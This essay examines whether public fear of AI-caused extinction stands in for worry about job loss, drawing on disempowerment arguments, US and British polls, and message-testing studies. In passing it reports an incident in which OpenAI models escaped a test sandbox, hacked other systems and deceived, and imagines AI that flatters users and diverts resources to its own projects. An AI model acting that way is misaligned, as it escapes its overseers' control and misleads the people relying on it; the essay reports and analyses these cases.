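Even if workers lost their bargaining power, someone would still own the AI. Davidson accepts that AI could concentrate power in a few capital owners, executives and officials, but doubts that they would lose control too if their AI systems were aligned. He argues that they could ask a truthful AI whether competition was leading them to ruin, and that they would be few enough to agree to stop. In notes he calls "very rough," he guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

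Davidson also tries to make the strongest case for the opposing view. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, selling systems that don't seek power but aren't fully truthful. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. They come to accept AI spending resources on its own projects, and those who object become a shrinking minority. He finds this scenario more convincing than he expected, but it still depends on AI being somewhat misaligned.

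Kulveit and colleagues argue that society could drift away from human interests even if each AI system did what its user asked. A company might order its AI to maximize profit, and a rival might have to do the same to survive. The main dispute is probably whether the people in charge could escape such a race. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, concludes that AI could disempower people in various ways, but that the most radical forms would require extremely powerful AI, which he considers speculative.

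If Davidson is right, the thesis is mostly reduced to an extreme version of the economic concern, in which a few people own nearly everything. This could still become a catastrophe, because very many people would die if the owners let billions go without food or energy, even though humans remained in control. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores a related possibility, in which AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls this a "tail risk," an unlikely but very damaging outcome, and complains that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed it.

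### Catastrophe by accumulation

Lost work could also contribute to a catastrophe by making society fragile. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI might cause extinction or permanent collapse. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent machine turning on humanity. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but do damage together.

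Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared. Basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes needed to fund it. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and mass surveillance have destroyed trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

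In this story, unemployment makes the collapse worse but doesn't start it. The cyberattack could happen in a country where everyone had a job, though a richer and more trusting society might recover from it. Kasirzadeh offers the scenario as an illustration and does not estimate how likely it is. She considers the objection that earlier civilizations fell without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is closely connected, citing the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but the world recovered from it. Jedlička argues that Kasirzadeh's scenario, like that of Kulveit and colleagues, includes feedback that makes risks worse but none that would limit them, such as organized opposition.

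Kasirzadeh uses the distinction to challenge the habit of separating existential risks from social ones. She cites Geoffrey Hinton, who said his concerns "are different" from Timnit Gebru's concerns about AI ethics. If social harms can accumulate into a catastrophe, the two kinds of risk overlap, but that would not make the decisive risk depend on jobs.

### Where the dangers come apart

A hostile AI could cause a disaster even at full employment, for example if a model escaped from the lab that trained it before any employer used it, and a perfectly obedient AI could still leave most people poor. A reader commenting on an article in Transformer, an AI publication, insisted that loss of control is not an extension of job displacement.

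The two dangers may still tend to appear together because both depend on what AI can do. In an exchange about *The Intelligence Curse*, Lermen argued that AI able to do every job would already be dangerous, because it could do the work of people who develop chemical, biological or military technology. He expects uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone, so he has trouble worrying about employment. The authors agreed that such AI would be dangerous, but thought someone should prepare in case humanity survives long enough to face the employment problem. Asked why the essays seemed to avoid mentioning extinction, they said they were writing mainly for a different audience and that their arguments needed only "merely catastrophic" risks.

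Lermen's point is that the dangers share a cause, which doesn't mean that one causes the other. A law requiring every company to keep its staff would not make AI less capable of designing a weapon. Gradual disempowerment is a stronger link because losing work is part of how the catastrophe happens, so protecting people's economic role could help prevent it.

### Which remedies address which danger

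Kasirzadeh recommends centralized controls for decisive risks, like those on nuclear weapons, and a network of bodies to monitor accumulative risks in different parts of society. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from AI taking jobs to people being unable to afford basic needs. It places much of the remedy after deployment, in how society integrates AI and provides for people. The table applies the same reasoning to six proposals, some of which lawmakers have put into bills. It separates gradual disempowerment from loss of control to a hostile AI because a remedy for one may do nothing about the other.

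| Remedy | Loss of control to a hostile AI | Lost income and concentrated wealth | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Reduces it if tests catch dangerous behavior | Little effect | Little effect, since obedient AI can also replace people |
| Shutdown requirement | Reduces it if the switch works on a system that resists | Little effect | Little effect once essential services rely on AI |
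| Layoff reporting | No direct effect | Helps governments direct aid | Gives early warning |
| Tax on automation | Small effect if it slows adoption | Reduces it if the money reaches people who lose work | Uncertain, since the government comes to rely on AI revenue |
| Public ownership stakes | No direct effect | Reduces it if everyone receives a share | Uncertain, since control of the stakes matters |
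| Halt to development | Reduces it while the halt lasts | Limits future losses, but existing AI can still replace workers | Delays it |

*Position* urges governments to pass a token tax on automation before they lose their incentive to care for citizens, which it warns will happen when most of their revenue comes from AI. But a successful token tax would itself increase the share of revenue that comes from AI. The tax could still help if the law sent the money directly to citizens, so that officials could not easily keep it.

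Public ownership has a similar problem. A government that owns part of an AI company gains when the company grows, which could make it slower to order a shutdown. Officials would have less reason to hesitate if citizens held the stakes in their own names, but millions of small shareholders might also oppose a shutdown because they would lose their dividends.

Of the six, a halt to development does the most against all three dangers, at least for a time. We can therefore learn more about which danger a person has in mind by asking what would persuade them to end a halt than by asking whether they support one. Proof that engineers could control the new systems would answer Ben's fear of extinction. Clara would also want to know how people will keep their influence once nobody needs their work.

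## What polls show about the two concerns

Pollsters rarely ask people who want AI development halted what would persuade them to let it resume. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is an exception. In that September poll, 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety. That condition concerns safety rather than jobs, though people who wanted a halt for other reasons may have picked this answer because it was closest to their view.

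Polls are more useful for two of the four tests for a proxy. One is whether fear of extinction is highest among people whose jobs are in danger, and the other is whether that fear rises and falls with worry about work.

### Jobs

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and the share who do is growing. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in late June 2026. In that survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected more. The share expecting fewer jobs rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%.

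Quinnipiac recorded a faster change. In the March edition of *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults, 70% thought AI was likely to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025.

Far fewer people fear for their own job. Among employed people in the March poll, 30% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. The polling firm Gallup asks workers a similar question about technology in general. The share who were worried rose seven points between 2021 and 2023, to 22%, the first large change since Gallup began asking in 2017 (Marketplace, 2023). *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a latest figure of 27%, seven points more than a year before, which implies that the share had slipped to about 20% in 2025.

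This gap can be rational, since a nurse can expect AI to eliminate office jobs and still feel safe in her own. But Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, suspects that people find it easier to predict a tougher job market than to picture it hurting them. The gap matters because the livelihood version of the proxy theory is about people's own work, and many of the 71% who expect fewer jobs feel no personal threat.

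### Extinction and human control

The polling firm YouGov has asked Americans since 2023 how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race." In April of that year, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). In November, 43% of 1,989 adults were (YouGov, 2023). The share fell to 37% by March 2025 and rose back to 43% that June, in a sample of 1,112 (YouGov, 2025).

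Someone might say she is "very concerned" because she thinks extinction is likely or because it would be terrible. YouGov also asked about likelihood in 2023, and 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, close to the share who were concerned. But YouGov found that 25% thought the same of an alien invasion, so evidently many people set a low bar for "somewhat likely."

Later polls worded the question differently. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed for The Argument, a magazine, between May 29 and June 3, 2026, said humanity would likely go extinct because of AI. In a mid-September poll for Politico, the firm Public First asked 2,064 adults how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could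 destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. Later that month, 73% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival.

| What people said about AI | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that it will end the human race | April 2023 | 46% | YouGov |
| Same question | November 2023 | 43% | YouGov |
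| Same question | March 2025 | 37% | YouGov |
| Same question | June 2025 | 43% | YouGov |
| Extinction is likely | May–June 2026 | 27% | Jain |
| At least a moderate risk that it destroys humanity | September 2026 | 63% | The Express Tribune |
| Concerned that it could threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% | Quinnipiac University |

Much of the gap between 27% and 73% probably comes from the polls asking different questions. A person who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten could sensibly tell Quinnipiac that she is concerned and tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely. Only the four YouGov figures can be compared over time, and they show no steady rise up to mid-2025.

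Fear for human survival can also be fear of how people will use AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about as many said the same of protecting workers. If 80% gave each answer, at least 60% must have given both, since only 20% didn't give the first and 20% didn't give the second. So most Americans want the government to do both. That alone can't show that they see the two as a single concern, because respondents didn't have to choose between the goals or connect them.

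One interviewee, Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, said his main worry was job losses, including his own, and pictured self-driving trucks running on the highway around the clock. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill people, and said he didn't know where AI would end up. Since he openly put his job first, he was probably not hiding one fear behind the other.

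### Britain

In April 2026, Opinium surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). Of these, 69% were worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI, 57% thought AI would eliminate far more jobs than it creates and lead to widespread unemployment, and 22% expected jobs to disappear fast enough to cause civil unrest. Employers, surveyed separately, were almost as worried about the economic impact (63%), but only 37% expected widespread unemployment.

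Only 24% of the public agreed that AI is positive for humanity, while 39% disagreed. These answers are a poor measure of concern about extinction, because people who disagreed may have been thinking of deepfakes or unemployment.

University students were as worried about job losses as everyone else (68%) and more likely to expect civil unrest (34%), yet 43% of them thought AI was positive for humanity. If worry about work easily led to pessimism about AI's effect on humanity, students should have been at least as pessimistic as the general public.

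### Worry without priority

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things that decide someone's vote. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters placed AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25% of all voters thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high. Since 27% thought extinction likely in total, the share of them who did not make AI a priority was:

25 ÷ 27 ≈ 93%

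Because the published figures are rounded, the share could be anywhere from 89% to 96%, or about nine in ten. Only about 2% of voters, roughly 60 people in the poll, both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two.

The same figures imply that about 4% of voters ranked AI highly without thinking extinction likely. So AI was a priority for about 7% of those who thought extinction likely (2 out of 27) and 5% of those who did not (4 out of 73). Rounding could erase or reverse that difference. Thinking that AI would probably cause extinction seems to have had little effect on whether people treated it as a voting issue.

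Perhaps many of these people do not believe it strongly enough to act on it. A quarter of Americans told YouGov that an alien invasion might wipe out humanity, but they were presumably not preparing for one. Others may expect extinction only in the distant future, or see no candidate who would prevent it. Few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage in handling AI.

Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives. He notes that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. He also compares AI to abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but gave little sign of how badly it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court did it. On this view, AI could suddenly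 matter much more to voters after a crisis. That is plausible, but it is a forecast, and Jain says anyone who claims to know the political implications is lying.

AI's low ranking among voters' top issues probably understates the economic concern more than the catastrophe concern. A voter who fears being replaced by software can name jobs or the economy as her top issue, but one who fears extinction has no obvious choice other than AI.

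Voters may still reward a candidate for a position on an issue they don't rank highly. In late September 2026, 71% of voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, according to Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). They could state that preference without giving anything up, because the question did not ask them to weigh guardrails against grocery prices.

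Very few people care about AI as much as Ana and Ben, the translators in the invented case, so a national poll of ordinary size includes too few campaigners like them to show which of the two is typical.

### Do people with threatened jobs fear extinction more?

No published poll seems to compare fear of extinction among workers who use AI equally often but face different levels of threat to their jobs, so the available evidence is indirect.

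Polls can set a rough limit on how much of the concern about human survival comes from worry about work. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 63% of adults had a job and 30% of those were concerned that AI might make it obsolete, which comes to about 19% of all adults. Even if all of them worried about human survival purely because of work, they would account for only 19 of the 73 percentage points in the September poll. Counting relatives' jobs raises the limit to 51 points, since 51% of respondents in an Economist/YouGov poll were very or somewhat worried about AI replacing jobs that they or their families depend on. That would still leave 22 points to explain. The limit is rough because it combines different polls and assumes that people who are anxious about work will admit it. Ana did when she complained about her pay, but some people might not.

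People who worry more about jobs also tend to be more pessimistic about AI in general. In the same Economist/YouGov poll, 74% of those who were very worried about jobs were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects on society, compared with 48% of those somewhat or slightly worried and 35% of those not worried at all. This pattern fits the proxy theory, but mass unemployment is itself a long-term effect on society, so many respondents may have reported the same worry twice.

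Frequent AI users are more likely to fear both that AI will end humanity and that they will lose their jobs. In 2023, 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* draws on four waves of Gallup surveys between 2023 and early 2026, in which workers who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to expect to lose their jobs within five years as those who used it a few times a month or year. If using AI raises both fears, the two will appear together even when neither causes the other.

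Makridis also found that well-structured management removed the link between AI use and anxiety about jobs. A study could test the proxy theory by checking whether such management also makes frequent AI users less afraid of extinction. If it did, worry about work would be a likely reason for that fear, because managers can make jobs feel safer but can't reduce the risk from a superintelligence.

Differences by income offer little support for the theory. Americans with family incomes under $50,000 were more worried about the jobs they rely on than those with higher incomes, by 56% to 47%. In a Quinnipiac University (2025) poll, 59% of people in households below $50,000 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 60% of those above $200,000 expected more good than harm. But expecting harm in daily life is very different from expecting extinction.

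The closest thing to a proper statistical analysis comes from the website Clearer Thinking, which measured how worried Americans were about 16 possible problems with AI. The data are from October 2025, according to the technical version by Travis M. In a regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant, demographics explained only 8% of the variation in overall concern. Being a woman and being spiritual had small effects, and income and social class did not usefully predict concern. Averaging the 16 worries could hide a link between income and fear of catastrophe, but a strong link should have had some visible effect on the average.

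Several groups also don't fit the pattern the theory predicts. Adults under 30 were the age group most worried about losing jobs they depend on (60%), but also the most optimistic about AI's long-term effects (33%). In another survey, YouGov asked about the chance that any technology, not only AI, would end the human race. Of people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned, nearly the same as the 41% of all Americans.

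Comparing white-collar and blue-collar workers would be an especially good test of the proxy theory. Quinnipiac found that 32% of white-collar workers were concerned that AI would make their own jobs obsolete, compared with 22% of blue-collar workers. If the theory is right, white-collar workers should also be more afraid of extinction. The two groups were about equally pessimistic about jobs in general, at 71% and 73%, which shows that general pessimism can easily differ from concern about one's own job.

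Some people may still fear extinction because they fear for their jobs, but these findings make that an unlikely explanation for most of the concern that pollsters record.

### The partisan split

Fear of extinction used to be about equally common in both American parties. In August 2023, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%.

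Other polls from September 2026 found a similar pattern, though the size of the gap varies. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. But Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to call the destruction of humanity "almost certain," according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). The gap was wider on a broader question in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans.

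If liberals' growing fear of extinction were really fear for their livelihoods, they should also have become more worried than conservatives about their own jobs. Surveys conflict on whether they are more worried. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 24% of employed Democrats and 26% of employed Republicans were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete. But ScienceBlog describes a survey in which 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. People can lose hours without their job becoming obsolete, which may explain part of the difference. Quinnipiac also interviewed only 800 employed people, so its figures for each party are imprecise.

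Democrats are more pessimistic than Republicans about other people's jobs. In the March poll, 78% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans expected AI to reduce job opportunities. The parties differ on AI's economic effects as well as on extinction, and something about politics may explain both differences.

One possible explanation is the influence of President Trump, who treats AI as an economic priority and has dismissed warnings of extinction. His supporters may have adopted his view, and his opponents may have moved the other way. Another is distrust of AI companies. Quinnipiac asked whether the people leading AI development represent the respondent's interests, and 54% of Democrats said they do not, compared with 35% of Republicans. Someone who distrusts the owners of AI may be more ready to believe that it will cause mass layoffs or that nobody will be able to stop it. Fear of extinction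 would then partly express the economic concern, as a worry about concentrated power rather than about the respondent's own job. This version of the proxy theory fits these polls best, but nobody has shown that distrust came first.

The timing is weak evidence of a political cause. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that in late 2024 Democrats were more likely than Republicans (56% to 45%) to be confident that AI would act in the public interest. It also found that attitudes have since shifted along party lines. Trump returned to office in January 2025. But Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern as late as October 2025, so the split may be quite recent or may depend on which worries a poll includes.

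Despite the split, most Democrats and most Republicans in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government both to protect workers and to keep AI under human control. They disagreed more about the pace of AI development, which about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought was too fast.

### Do the two concerns rise and fall together?

The two concerns did not move together in the first half of 2025. In YouGov's polls, concern about AI ending the human race rose from 37% to 43% between March and June. From August 2024 to June 2025, the share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% to 31%. Worry about losing one's own job or hours stayed at 34% or 35% in every poll from July 2023 onward. The rise in concern about extinction is barely larger than sampling error could produce, but the fall in expected job losses is far too large to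 be sampling error. If fear for jobs had been driving fear of extinction, fear of extinction should have fallen too.

Over the following year both concerns grew, at least among liberals. This is weaker evidence for a connection than it looks, because AI also became more capable and more familiar, which can increase both concerns. The share of Americans who used AI to research topics rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026.

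News about only one of the dangers makes a better test, and in September 2026 there were prominent warnings about catastrophe rather than jobs. A researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives." Dario Amodei, who runs the company, then published an essay urging the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down.

Many people took the warnings seriously. In the Politico poll, which began within days of Amodei's essay, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. A few days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. YouGov said concern was rising quickly in the United States, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of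 AI* described a similar change in Britain after the same week of warnings.

It's harder to say how much fear of extinction rose because of them. Politico and Quinnipiac both found high levels of concern, but neither had asked the same question shortly before. The nearest earlier Quinnipiac question dates from 2023, when 54% thought AI would threaten humanity and 31% thought it would help, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*. That 54% isn't directly comparable with the later 73%, because people in 2023 had to choose between "threaten" and "help", while people in the later poll could say they were "somewhat concerned" about a potential threat.

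Worry about jobs had risen before the warnings, with Quinnipiac recording an increase in March and Pew in June. Gallup (2026) had also found that Americans' attitudes toward AI and its effect on jobs became less favorable after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. Saad published the 27% figure on September 15, just after the resignation, but Gallup conducted the 2023 poll from August 1 to 23. If it kept to the same schedule in 2026, the interviews ended before the researcher resigned.

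Only one of these pollsters, Quinnipiac, asked a relevant question both before and after the warnings. In March, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in September 53% did. A sharp rise in fear for one's livelihood would probably have pushed this number up. It stayed about the same, which suggests that alarm about catastrophe did little to change what people expected for their own lives, much as extinction headlines barely changed worry about immediate harms in most of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Day-to-day life covers much more than work, though. A pollster could have settled whether alarm about extinction raised fears about jobs by asking the same people about both in August and again in late September.

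## Using job loss to introduce the risk of catastrophe

Most Americans worry about AI, but few base their vote on it, so campaigners who want to prevent a catastrophe can put little pressure on politicians. Some therefore begin with other concerns. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the general public, told Transformer in *The AI safety movement needs normies* that extinction is his primary concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination." He wants to reach people who worry about their children, a nearby data center or new AI policies at the office.

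This is a strategic proxy, and Sherman is open about that. It can work only if everyday harms such as job loss move people more than extinction does, and if people worried about their jobs then come to support measures against catastrophe. Most of the research examines which message moves people, and much less of it examines whether concern about jobs leads to concern about catastrophe.

### Which messages Americans found compelling

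Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, make the fullest case for shifting the subject from catastrophe to more concrete concerns. They believe the danger of extinction is real and want the public to demand rules against it. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. The others work for Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations.

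On October 20 and 21, 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans online. They had written 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and respondents picked the most and the least compelling. This technique, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything as important. Each person answered 15 questions and so saw each message about three times:

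15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3.3

Messages about jobs did best on average. Those about children also did well, and their scores varied least. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen message can make a whole theme look weak. The average for mental health, for example, was pulled down by an unpopular message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real.

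The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary of the research, calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics." In the detailed results, however, it ranked worst or second worst in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method only compares messages with each other, so it can show that a warning about jobs beats a warning about extinction, but not that either would get anyone to sign a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues also ran focus groups, in which people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can therefore do best in the comparison and still lead people to retrain rather than take political action.

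In a study of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on the labor market and substantial demand for government action. Even so, AI has not become a strongly polarizing political issue in advanced democracies.

Americans responded much less to the gap between rich and poor than to the prospect of losing work, which makes it harder to treat economic concern as one popular cause.

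Trippenbach and colleagues don't expect to mobilize everyone and recommend concentrating on two groups, "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians," from an earlier survey of five countries. That survey, presented in Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), sorted more than 10,000 people by their answers to polarizing questions and identified five groups as closest to taking civic action. But the researchers chose these groups partly because their members already worried about AI or their jobs and were already inclined to act. We would therefore expect them to look easy to mobilize, and their selection is little evidence of whether a message about jobs would mobilize anyone else.

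### Why warnings of extinction might fail

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People defend themselves against reminders of death by avoiding them or dismissing the message. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI improves itself very quickly feels unrealistic. And they engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, which is hard with a machine takeover.

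*The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that Trippenbach and colleagues credit with mobilizing the public, is an awkward case. It was full of death, and a full nuclear war had never happened. They reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War, so the danger was not remote to them. That is a good answer, but it undermines the first explanation, that reminders of death make people turn away. If that were true, the film should have failed however familiar its subject was. The main problem with warnings of AI extinction may be that people find them hard to believe.

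In that case, a vivid real event should help. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people rarely searched online for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press prominently covered suicides linked to AI. The timing is suggestive, but it cannot show that the same readers went on to care about other dangers from AI.

### A British trial with a different winner

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, wanted to measure action more directly. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Nadel (2025), the group's director, proposed experiments that would present people with different harms from AI and record whether they signed a petition or joined a campaign group. Nadel wanted to give AI safety campaigners and their funders evidence they could use immediately.

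In the group's preregistered, randomized 2026 trial, 3,467 British adults read about various harms. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The index probably measures the harms relative to one another, since the top harm scored exactly 100. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act, and job loss does not necessarily move four times as many people as extinction. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is better evidence of willingness to act than a stated intention, but it is unclear from the overall figure which harm persuaded them.

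According to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), AI-enabled warfare worried people most. The network concludes from this that warfare is the subject most likely to lead to protests. But environmental harm topped the index of willingness to act, so the subject that worries people most may not be the one that mobilizes them most.

Job loss beat extinction in both countries, as Sherman's argument requires. But it came first in the American test and well behind environmental harm in the British one. The tests used different methods and different lists of messages, as well as being run in different countries. Trippenbach and colleagues included no environmental message in the American test, so job loss may have come first partly because a stronger message was missing. A British campaigner who only wanted the most effective opening would probably talk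 about the environment. People can oppose a data center in a particular town, but it is less obvious whom to petition about the future of office work.

It is unclear who paid for the trial. In early December 2025 Nadel was asking for $52,747 on the crowdfunding site Manifund and had raised nothing there. Social Change Lab had received about $240,000 over the previous year for its general costs and its work on AI safety, climate and animal rights. The donors Nadel lists include the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, the craigslist Charitable Fund and the Climate Emergency Fund.

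### From layoffs to a kill switch

The closest thing to a test of the whole route, from jobs to catastrophe, comes from the research firm Engagious. In July and August 2026, it held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. These were dial tests, in which participants turn a dial to show how they feel about a script as they hear it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a script with four stages:

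1. Current problems, namely jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and loss of privacy.
2. An incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox," or sealed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception.
3. Future dangers, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, or AI threatens people by itself.
4. Six measures: federal testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch," tighter export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centers.

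The script opens with jobs, but none of the six measures would save jobs or support people who had lost them. This suggests that the script uses jobs only to introduce the subject and is more about catastrophe. The script is also fairly candid, because listeners hear about catastrophe before anyone asks them to support anything.

Participants in the first round supported the measures whether or not they worried about a catastrophe, so campaigners can apparently win approval for a kill switch without first convincing anyone that machines might end humanity. It is then unclear why the script needs its third stage. One possible reason is that people in a focus group can approve of a measure without having to act on it. People who fear for their lives may be more likely to remember the kill switch on election day than people who only like the idea.

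The argument about catastrophe was the weak part of Engagious's first script. It cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Then more details of the Hugging Face incident emerged. Fortune (2026) reports that after two OpenAI models escaped a sandbox in July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and the future dangers stopped sounding like scaremongering.

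The incident probably made a difference, but it was not the only change between the rounds. The new script included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing. Engagious also tested an opposing, optimistic script but describes its arguments as weak, so the safety script was never tested against strong opposing arguments.

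The results support the side-roads tactic less than they first appear to. Engagious expected that talking about current problems would earn it credibility, which it could then use to introduce catastrophe. In the first round, that credibility did not extend to its warnings about catastrophe among conservatives. An actual escape by an AI system made the danger plausible, but Engagious reports no group that heard about the escape without first hearing about jobs and other current problems, so the opening may have helped, or the escape may have been persuasive enough alone.

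People can also change their minds without hearing about layoffs first. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard event with a talk and a two-sided conversation about the danger. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, and the people who knew least about the subject changed their views the most. But the audience had chosen to attend, and its starting median of 50% is hardly typical.

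Engagious does not name a client or funder. It is also the only one of the three message studies to run its tests after the July incident. Trippenbach et al. and Social Change Lab tested extinction messages before most people could connect them to a real event, and before a resigning Anthropic researcher's warning went viral in September, so those messages might do better now.

### Job loss as a party message

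Party strategists also test messages about AI and jobs, but to win votes. In March 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research published *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a set of slides based on online surveys of between 2,716 and 8,559 Americans. AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues, but its importance had risen more than that of any other issue over the past year. Asked what the government should prioritize, 58% chose helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits technology companies' profits, while 20% chose incentives for those companies to innovate, even if jobs disappear.

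The last slide summarizes experiments that measured how much each of more than 1,000 videos increased support for Democrats. "AI-specific populism" did better than other topics. A sample script warns that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. It then promises an "American Stability Plan" with a guaranteed new job, protected income of up to $250,000, free health insurance and secure housing. Corporations and billionaires who profit from AI would pay for it.

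The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, responded with *Polling as Propaganda*, which called the slides a Democratic messaging document. It objected that the questions forced people to choose between workers and corporate profits, although new technology can raise living standards broadly. It also accused Blue Rose of priming respondents with talk of a rigged economy, highlighting the most alarming numbers and testing a false claim about job losses.

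ITIF is right to criticize the 75% figure. Blue Rose gives no source for it, and it is far higher than even Frey and Osborne's 47%, which was not a forecast. ITIF's criticism of the question about workers and profits is also reasonable, because someone who wants both innovation and help for the unemployed could only answer "not sure" or pick the less objectionable option.

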